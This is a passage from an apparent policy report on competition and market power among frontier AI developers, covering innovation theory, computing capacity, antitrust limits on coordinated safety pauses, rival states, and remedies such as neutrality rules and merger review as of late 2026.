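*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) reached a less favourable conclusion about monopolists. Suppose a breakthrough would earn $150 billion for whoever had it and make the old models worthless. A newcomer would gain the full $150 billion, but a monopolist already earning $100 billion would gain only $50 billion, because the new profit would replace the old. If the research cost $70 billion, only the newcomer would pay for it. Economists call this weaker incentive the replacement effect.

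Arrow assumed that the monopolist faced no competition for the invention. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum added competition and uncertainty. In her model, a company's research spending buys a constant chance of success, so the probability of a discovery by time *t* is:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−*ht*)

Here *h* is the success rate. If *h* is 5% a month, the chance of a discovery within a year is about 45%. Spending more raises *h* but never guarantees success, so a monopolist can't be sure of winning by outspending everyone.

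A simplified version shows how competition changes the monopolist's incentive. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else makes the breakthrough if the monopolist doesn't. Without a breakthrough of its own, the monopolist expects to keep (1 − *q*) × $100 billion, so its gain from succeeding is:

$150 billion − (1 − *q*) × $100 billion

The monopolist's gain is $50 billion if nobody else is trying, $100 billion if others have an even chance of succeeding, and $150 billion if they are certain to succeed. The newcomer gains $150 billion in every case. The monopolist therefore has less reason than the newcomer to do the research, but the difference shrinks as the threat to its old profits grows, and disappears if others are certain to succeed.

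### Which result would apply to AI

Pre-emption is more likely when a working method is already for sale and would add little to what the monopolist can do. The replacement effect matters more when success is uncertain and the breakthrough would make existing models obsolete. Both could apply to the same dominant developer, which might first neglect the search for a new method and then buy the start-up that found one.

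The old models might not become worthless, however. A monopolist could sell the new model to demanding customers and keep the old one as a cheap option, while a newcomer would have only the new one. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, find that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a newcomer to add a product that is merely different from its old one, but not one of higher quality. An AI model for controlling factory robots might count as different, whereas a better general-purpose model would count as higher quality. Gilbert cites an earlier economic model in which, for some patterns of customer demand, the monopolist gains more than a newcomer even from a better product.

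Experience could also decide the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) shows that even a small lead can make rivals give up if enough research guarantees a discovery. If past research doesn't improve a company's chances, nobody can get ahead and everyone keeps competing. Dominant developers' experience would therefore give them a large advantage if the new method built on their existing work, but little if it made that work irrelevant.

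A leader with useful experience won't necessarily spend the most on research. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader sometimes spends less because what it already knows gives it a good chance of success. A follower then spends more and catches up.

### Evidence on competition and innovation

In the best-known study of the question, Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues (2005) found an "inverted U", with the most innovation at a moderate level of competition. They argue that competition encourages innovation by firms that are level with their rivals but discourages it by firms that are behind. Suppose two equally good developers earn $10 billion each, and if one gets ahead, it earns $50 billion and the other earns nothing. Getting ahead is worth $40 billion to a developer level with its rival, and catching up is worth $10 billion to one that is behind. If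 fiercer price competition cuts the profit of equally good developers to $2 billion each, getting ahead is worth $48 billion but catching up is worth only $2 billion.

The study measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. Shapiro (2012) notes in *Competition and Innovation* that the margins averaged 4% and that innovation peaked at about 5%. Most margins were between zero and 10%, so the results are weak evidence about a monopolist with much larger profits. Shapiro also objects that the study's industry categories were far too broad to represent real markets. In the underlying theory, more competition means that rivals can copy an invention more fully, not that more companies are trying to invent something.

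According to Shapiro, the related claim that moderately concentrated industries innovate most has not held up well. Some industries offer more opportunities for invention, and a successful invention can itself make a market concentrated. In 2013 Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the Aghion study's analysis with American manufacturers and found slightly less innovation where competition was stronger.

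Shapiro argues that the chance to win profitable customers with a better product, and to keep enough of the reward, encourages innovation. Research on industries that removed barriers to entry supports him, because productivity usually rose afterwards, often within existing companies. But much of this evidence concerns ordinary efficiency, which is easier to measure than breakthroughs. In 2021 slides published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, Gilbert asks whether courts should presume that monopoly harms innovation and answers "probably yes", though he adds that courts have not decided monopolisation cases on that basis.

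Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI developers invest less in better models than would be best for their customers. For every dollar of benefit that buyers get from an improvement without paying for it, rival developers lose about 74 cents of profit. Buyers therefore gain more than rivals lose, but the developer has no reason to take that into account. In the researchers' simulations, a cartel releases models less often than competing developers do. These calculations leave out accidents and misuse, so they can't show whether a slower race would be better for the public.

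### Computing capacity waiting for a new method

Existing data centres could make a restarted race much faster. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used for training doubled about every six months during the deep-learning era, as developers built more capacity. After a long plateau, much of the capacity needed for the next advance might already exist.

Suppose a developer uses 10% of its computing for research and 90% to serve customers, then switches to an even split when the new method appears. Its research computing rises fivefold almost at once, an increase that would take about 14 months at the earlier rate of growth. If its data centres were full, it would have to turn away 44% of its customers' work, so it would make the switch only for a method that looked very promising.

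Idle capacity would cost less to divert, but there might not be much of it. Data centres are cheap to run once built, so their owners would usually rather sell computing at a low price than leave chips unused. A dominant developer might still keep some capacity idle to deter competitors. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that spare capacity can discourage newcomers because an established company could use it to expand and cut prices if they entered the market. That capacity would also give the developer a head start in a new race.

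The stock of computing could also shrink. If demand stayed flat, companies would have little reason to replace worn-out chips, and they might sell their power connections to other industries. The new method might also need a different kind of processor. Long contracts make a sudden shortage less likely for some developers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy computing until 2045, which could be a burden during a levelling-off but a great advantage afterwards.

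The effect on the race would depend on how computing capacity was divided among developers. A developer with most of it could take the time to be careful, whereas three developers with similar amounts could all start large training runs within weeks.

### Could a few developers agree to go slowly?

A small group of developers can keep an agreement to go slowly more easily than a large group can. Suppose the developers share $20 billion of profit equally each year. One that secretly speeds up takes all of it for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. The cheater makes as much as it would from two years of keeping the agreement if there are two developers, but as much as from ten years if there are ten, so the temptation is much greater in the larger group.

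Zhang and colleagues also estimate that each developer would lose much less market share if all stopped together than if it stopped alone. But a breakthrough could make an agreement harder to keep. If a developer that cheated gained a lasting lead, the others could not punish it later. They could monitor a few huge data centres for cheating, but not every small laboratory if the new method needed little computing. Open-weight and foreign developers might never have joined the agreement.

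### What competition law allows

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines how American law would treat Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's plan for developers to pause together. Under the plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers then pause similar work until they have adequate precautions.

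The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

| Arrangement | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
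| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable risk that a court treats it as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer has a contract with the same auditor, whose findings make all of them pause | Uncertain, though a court might weigh the benefits |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

Felstead thinks most other safety work, including joint tests and reports of accidents, would probably survive an antitrust challenge. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models. Two developers would face much more legal risk if they agreed on a minimum price for safer models, or agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers. Even without such an agreement, exchanging planned release dates could help them avoid competing.

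OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, which could create an illegal agreement between the two companies.

Concentration can reduce the legal room for cooperation. Under guidelines the American authorities issued in 2000, competitors could generally work together without legal challenge if their combined market share was no more than 20%. Joint research was also safe from challenge if at least three other independent efforts could take its place. In a market with four developers, if two combined their research, only two other efforts would remain. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead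 doubts that these limits would have helped frontier developers. An agreement between the companies best able to slow a race would also restrict competition the most.

Felstead suggests amending the 1993 law on joint research, which doesn't protect agreements to limit output. The amendment would allow a pause that responded to a specific danger, had a time limit and was open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for the risks of frontier models. The draft is narrower than a general exemption for slowing AI, which divided officials and antitrust experts in 2026. But it protects sharing "information or assistance", which might not cover a joint pause.

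### Rival states and national champions

A domestic agreement would do less to slow the race if another country kept racing. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index from the number of frontier models that each country's developers release. This index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, while the index for individual developers stayed near 500. By this measure, many companies compete, but almost all of them are in the United States or China.

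The 2026 figure is less reliable than it looks because it covers only 23 models released by July. It matches a count of 16 models from one country, six from another and one from a third. If the leading country had released one fewer model and the second country one more, the index would have been about 5,200. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones released 68, which puts the index at about 4,100. The count also treats every model equally, whatever its ability or sales.

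Computing power is much less evenly divided, at least at the largest sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't give national totals. Still, a new method that needed a huge amount of computing power would probably favour American developers, while one that needed little would give both countries a similar chance.

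China has other ways to slow its competitors. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu explains that losing access to gallium is a greater danger than paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1% more expensive, but a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip. Export bans would make existing computing capacity more valuable, because they limit the supply of new chips without affecting those already installed.

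This rivalry gives governments a reason to protect a national champion. They might let their largest developer buy its competitors, or excuse it from rules that would slow it down. A foreign competitor would also weaken the replacement effect. In the earlier example, a monopolist with no rivals gained $50 billion from a breakthrough. If a foreign developer had a 60% chance of making the breakthrough instead, the monopolist would gain $110 billion. A domestic monopoly might therefore race almost as hard as a competitive industry, unless governments agreed on limits. Developers in the United States and China released about 90% of the frontier models of 2025, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the field.

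Protection could also weaken the champion. Shapiro cites Michael Porter's research, which found that companies sheltered from international competition tend to fall behind and lose their ability to export. A country with several developers also has more chances to find a new method. If each of three developers had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66%. A single champion with the same total budget could try three approaches, but companies often find this difficult. Intel, for example, struggled to develop two competing processor designs at once.

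## Which remedies could limit concentration, and at what cost?

Some remedies would help more companies build competitive models. Others would leave a few developers leading the market but limit how they treat the companies that depend on them. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain specifically requires model developers to serve competing application makers on equal terms.

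| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonable discrimination | Cutting off or slowing competing applications | Disputes over which customers are alike | None specific to models |
| Separating models from applications | The motive to favour one's own applications | Loss of cheaper or better combined products | None |
| Utility regulation | High prices and poor quality under a monopoly | Less innovation | None for models |
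| Data portability and interoperability | High switching costs | Privacy and security risks | Partial, mainly in the EU |
| Merger and partnership review | Purchases of competitors | Less funding for start-ups | Yes, with gaps |
| Public computing capacity | Too few organisations able to train or study models | Public money | Small programmes |
| Support for open-weight models | Dependence on closed models | Easier misuse | Some support, no duty to publish |

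### Equal treatment for competing applications

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator research group, proposes a ban on "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers. A developer could still charge more for faster service, but it would have to offer outside companies the same terms as its own applications and the companies it invests in.

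Ramzanali and Rajan's sample bill covers price, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to particular versions of a model. It would also stop developers from charging a fee for switching models, or from using an application maker's private business information to compete with it. They believe the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, which got less than five days' notice. It would also apply to OpenAI's dealings with Harvey, a legal application that uses its models. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, so OpenAI has a reason to favour it over other legal start-ups, though the paper gives no evidence that it has done so.

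In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) urge Congress and the American states to adopt rules to this effect. Brookings supports the proposal, even though Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors. Wheeler used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which has applied similar rules to telephone and internet companies.

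The FTC could try to impose equal treatment by regulation, but companies would almost certainly sue. Courts could order it in antitrust cases, but only one developer at a time. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore prefer a new law, which Brookings considers unlikely in the current political climate. A proposal published by Vanderbilt University (2024) would make equal treatment a condition of government contracts, but this would work only if developers valued the contracts more than the freedom to favour themselves.

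Equal prices alone wouldn't protect independent companies. Suppose a developer charges everyone $10 a month per customer for its model and sells its own application for $12. If the rest of the application costs $5 to provide, an independent company must charge at least $15 to break even. The developer pays the $10 to itself, so it can still make money at $12 if running the model costs less than $7 per customer. A regulator would have to check whether the application would be profitable if the developer paid the same price for the model as outsiders do.

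The sample bill is also broad. It applies to anyone who offers a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt), so a start-up would have the same duties as Anthropic. It bans bundling a model with any product that isn't needed to provide it, which might stop Google from including Gemini in its office software even if customers wanted it.

### Who profits when applications compete

More competition between applications can make the model developer richer. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, show this with a theoretical model of one developer and two competing applications. The developer has no application of its own. It charges the application makers for using its AI model and for fine-tuning the model on their data, which improves the application's quality. Demand for the first application is:

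*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ − *a*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *q*₁ + *b*(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Here *p* is price and *q* is quality. The strength of price competition, *a*, measures how readily customers move to the cheaper application, and *b* measures how readily they move to the higher-quality one.

This example leaves out fine-tuning for now and assumes that when both applications charge the same price, each sells 20,000 subscriptions minus 1,000 for every dollar of that price. The developer charges the application makers $10 per subscription and has negligible running costs. Without price competition (*a* = 0), each application costs $15 and sells 5,000 subscriptions, so the developer earns $50,000 from each. With strong price competition (*a* = 2), the price falls to $12.50 and sales rise to 7,500. The developer then earns $75,000 from each application, while each application maker's profit falls from $25,000 to $18,750.

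Stronger price competition among application makers can reduce the developer's profit when the developer also sells them fine-tuning. Lower prices make each extra customer less valuable, so application makers spend less on improving quality. The developer then sells less fine-tuning, and the poorer applications are used less. Qian and colleagues find that stronger price competition raises the developer's profit only if competition over quality is fairly weak. Stronger competition over quality always raises the developer's profit and benefits consumers, but it reduces the application makers' profits.

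Price competition doesn't always help consumers either. In this model, it helps them when fine-tuning is expensive but hurts them when fine-tuning is cheap, because the loss of quality then outweighs the lower price. One passage of policy advice in the paper reverses this condition, but the formal results and the abstract both match the version given here.

A neutrality rule could therefore protect application makers without reducing the developer's power over the model market. This result depends heavily on there being only one developer. In the example with strong price competition, if competition between developers cut the model fee from $10 to $4, each application would cost $8 and sell 12,000 subscriptions but bring in only $48,000 in model fees. The theory also doesn't cover a developer that favours its own application, which is the main problem the neutrality rule is meant to solve.

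### Separating models from applications

A stricter remedy would forbid companies that sell models from owning applications. A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) proposes this kind of structural separation, among other tools. Separation would remove the motive for self-preferencing, so regulators wouldn't have to look for hidden differences in service.

Separation could also raise prices. In the example above, a single company that owned the model and both applications would charge $10 and sell 10,000 subscriptions to each. Separate companies would charge between $12.50 and $15, because the developer and the application maker would each add a profit margin. If several developers competed to supply the model, their margins would be small and separation would raise prices less, but it would also be less necessary.

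Brookings rejects separating models from applications because developers bring unusual skills to applications such as coding. Separation would require OpenAI to give up ChatGPT and Anthropic to give up Claude Code. Regulators would also have to decide where a model ends and an application begins, which is difficult when a developer trains a model to use particular tools. A milder version would keep the model and applications in one company but run the model as a separate division, as BT did with Britain's local telephone network in 2006.

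### Regulating a developer as a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman propose treating concentrated parts of the AI industry like public utilities. The usual method lets a company collect:

allowed revenue = operating costs + *r* × capital invested

Suppose a regulator allows a developer an 8% annual return on its $100 billion of data centres. If the developer's operating costs are $40 billion a year, it may collect $48 billion a year, which covers those costs and an $8 billion return. The regulator could count safety work as an operating cost, so careful testing wouldn't reduce profits.

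But the company has little reason to save money. If it cuts its operating costs by $5 billion, the regulator eventually cuts its revenue by the same amount. If it builds another $10 billion of data centres, it may earn another $0.8 billion a year, whether or not customers need them. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this tendency to overbuild in 1962.

Goldstein and Salib reply that utility regulation would be a "disaster" for AI. A regulator would have to decide which improvements were worth paying for, but even leading experts disagree about how AI will develop. They would rather let many companies make large investments, most of which fail. They also point out that Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals conflict, since utility regulation manages a monopoly while public funding for new companies is meant to end one.

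The objection to utility regulation is strongest while the technology is changing quickly. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year, so a price cap that matched costs in January would be 13 times the cost by the next January. If progress levelled off and costs became stable, a regulator could set sensible prices, and there would be less innovation to lose. Utility regulation would then make sense if one developer still controlled access to models and customers had no good open-weight alternative.

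Narechania and Sitaraman also support "cooperative governance", which would give users a share of developers' profits. Goldstein and Salib object that leading developers currently put all their profits into research. They prefer to share the gains from AI through taxes and ordinary regulation.

### Moving data and connecting services

Data portability lets customers take their records to another supplier, and interoperability lets products from different companies work together. Both reduce switching costs. In the earlier example, a company could save $100,000 a year by switching models but had to spend $200,000 to switch. If portability halved that cost, the switch would pay for itself in one year instead of two.

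In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) support open protocols that let an AI application use a customer's information wherever it is stored. Large services such as Gmail, Slack and Facebook would have to give authorised applications access to data that users own and have agreed to share. The same approach could apply to conversation histories and AI agents' memories of their users. This would address Colville's concern that people could become locked into agents from companies whose other products they already use.

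European data-protection law already lets people move personal data they have provided to a company, but it doesn't clearly cover everything an AI agent has inferred about them. Moving the data also doesn't make a new model behave like the old one, so a business would still have to retest its prompts and tools.

The main danger is that a thief could use the same connection. An agent's memory might include a customer's medical problems, bank details and travel plans, and a dishonest application could get them all after one careless click by the customer. Regulators could require security checks before an application gets access, but the checks would need a deadline and an appeals process, or a large platform could use them to delay competitors.

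### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger control is the most legally established remedy, but it doesn't cover some important deals. The EU normally reviews a purchase only if at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million in EU sales, according to Bologa. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could therefore avoid review. Germany and Austria also consider the price of a deal, which would bring more purchases of promising companies with low sales under review.

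Companies can also gain a start-up's staff and technology without formally buying it. After OpenAI's attempt to buy the coding start-up Windsurf failed, Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest. Authorities could treat a deal like Google's as a merger if it moves most of a start-up's valuable staff.

Stricter merger review could reduce funding for new companies. Suppose a start-up costs $60 million to create and has a 10% chance of selling for $1 billion. Its expected value is $100 million. If authorities blocked half of such sales, and a successful start-up was worth only $100 million on its own, the expected value would fall to $55 million, which is less than the cost of creating it, and investors would not fund it.

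Partnerships raise a similar problem. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FTC's finding that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips to supply its AI partner. Authorities could ban such preferential treatment or limit cloud companies' influence over the developers they fund. Banning the investments themselves might have reduced competition, since Amazon's and Google's money helped Anthropic become OpenAI's main competitor.

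### Public computing and open-weight models

Governments could provide computing power to universities and small companies that can't afford it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists computing as one of four chokepoints, along with data, access to models and distribution. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that researchers also need computing power to check developers' claims without depending on the companies they are studying. The Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, has called for the government to compete in the market as well as regulate it.

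Existing subsidy programmes are too small to create a frontier developer. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing's city government offers 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year in computing subsidies, and Shenzhen offers 500 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent as much as Beijing's annual subsidy budget about every three hours. Subsidies of this size can still pay for independent testing and specialised models.

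Subsidies can also enrich the dominant developer. In Qian and colleagues' theory, subsidising the computing used for fine-tuning always raises the developer's profit. Consumers benefit too, but their gain exceeds the subsidy's cost only when fine-tuning is fairly cheap and the subsidy rate isn't too high. Goldstein and Salib expect public spending to replace private investment that would have happened anyway, except when a state project has a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue.

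Governments could pay for open-weight models or publish those they train themselves. Once AI progress levels off, one good open model could limit closed developers' prices for years, though someone would have to pay for its maintenance and security fixes. A company that publishes one model has no duty to publish the next, and CERRE's *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector* (2025), a report from a European think tank, considers the risk that companies might lose access to open models.

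Government policy can unintentionally increase demand for open-weight models. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports that American restrictions on leading models in 2026 made access to them seem less reliable and encouraged customers to consider open alternatives. One alternative, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reportedly came close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on several benchmarks.

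### Investigations in late 2026

Most of the current investigations concern chips, cloud computing and access to users. In the United States, the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which designs the basic plans for many processors and now competes with some of its customers in data-centre chips. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could tie open-model developers to Nvidia's chips. European officials are also examining the deal, and Bologa reports that ten civil-society groups have asked for a full investigation. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips. An EU court is due to rule in December on whether the European Commission could review Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, which, like the Hugging Face deal, was below the usual sales threshold.

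The EU also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that many businesses need to reach customers. In December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026). The Commission cited their size and the difficulty of leaving them. The act's interoperability rules don't yet apply to cloud computing, but the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, is considering extending them so that customers can use several clouds at once. She said that "more investigations are on the way", according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

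The DMA has a large gap in its coverage of AI. In its April 2026 review of the act, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list of covered services, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains. The act still applies to AI inside a gatekeeper's existing services and to AI that fits another listed category, such as virtual assistants, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. It can therefore cover Gemini inside Google Search, but it gives the Commission no clear power over Anthropic's direct sale of model access.

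The DMA is faster than ordinary antitrust law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google was illegally favouring its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services in search results, a little over two years after the investigation opened. The original Google Shopping decision took seven years. The Commission's fines on Google that day came to €890 million, and Digital Journal's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) warns that they could worsen relations with the United States. European enforcement therefore risks American retaliation, even when the case itself is sound.

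The Commission can also act before it finishes a case. It has ordered Meta to restore competing AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp, including free service messages, for up to three years while the Commission investigates. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that the assistants didn't need WhatsApp. An order like this could keep an application maker in business during a dispute over access to a model.

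Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules specifically for it. The CMA has given Google this status in search, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) would extend the status to Microsoft's business software. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome* describes a proposal to add assistants such as ChatGPT to the screens where people choose a search engine.

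Google opposes the UK plan to include AI assistants on search choice screens, while OpenAI wants more assistants to qualify. The search company DuckDuckGo warns that the method of allocating places could favour large AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), so a remedy for Google's dominance might strengthen OpenAI's position. The CMA was still considering the responses in early November, as Wraight reports in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026).

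### When more competition means less safety

A duty to serve customers equally could conflict with keeping a dangerous model from the public. If each customer with access has a 1% chance of losing control of the model to criminals, the chance of at least one such loss is 11% with 12 customers and 63% with 100. A developer could therefore have a good reason to serve some security companies and refuse others that are just as trustworthy.

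Ramzanali and Rajan's bill would make such a refusal risky, because it covers access to model versions. It lets developers refuse foreign adversaries and people under sanctions. Another exemption, for malicious activity and security incidents, seems to be misworded. Read literally, it excuses developers from protecting against these dangers, though it is presumably meant to let them refuse service for that reason. Even a corrected exemption might not cover a model that is too dangerous for even honest customers to have. The developer would then have to persuade a court that its restriction was reasonable.

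A better rule could let developers restrict a model if they published the conditions for access and applied the same conditions to their own application teams. A safety regulator could assess the danger and set a date for reviewing the restriction. Excluded companies could then challenge a restriction that protected the developer's sales more than the public. The bill's requirement to publish policies on service quality would also have made it harder for Anthropic to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers.

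Open-weight models create a more permanent conflict between competition and safety, since nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. The first open-weight model with a particular ability brings most of the competition and most of the danger. A government could therefore pay for a model that matched what was already freely available, but delay one with new abilities until software companies had fixed the flaws it could find. A year's delay might make the model obsolete during rapid progress, but the model would still be useful if progress had levelled off.

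Remedies that create more frontier developers could also increase the pressure to cut corners on safety. Liability and minimum safety standards would reduce that danger without protecting the existing leaders from competition.

### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib argue that the best response to market power in AI may be "nothing, at least for now". Leading developers can earn high profits for a while, which encourages them to innovate, but cheaper models soon catch up. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of enterprise API spending fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% by the end of 2025. A rule aimed at OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have targeted the wrong company, and the fixed costs of complying with it could have slowed Anthropic's rise.

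Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a leader can do harm even if it is soon replaced. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader has a few months of power over the companies that need its model. Application makers may go out of business in that time, and a temporary advantage can become permanent if the leader uses it to win customers who later find it hard to switch. Windsurf, however, survived and now offers more than 20 models.

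Whether authorities should wait to regulate depends partly on how quickly they could act later. Suppose an early rule would cost $2 billion a year in lost innovation, or $20 billion over ten years. Suppose also that without the rule, there is a 20% chance that a monopoly forms and costs customers $20 billion a year until authorities act. The expected cost of waiting is then $8 billion if they take two years to act and $40 billion if they take ten, compared with $20 billion for the early rule.

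Governments could review acquisitions and exclusive contracts now, because these are hard to undo, and save neutrality rules for developers that stay dominant for several years. If progress levelled off, the market might change too rarely to justify delaying those rules further. Regulators would still need to check whether open-weight models had already solved the problem. An expiry date would make a mistaken rule easier to correct.
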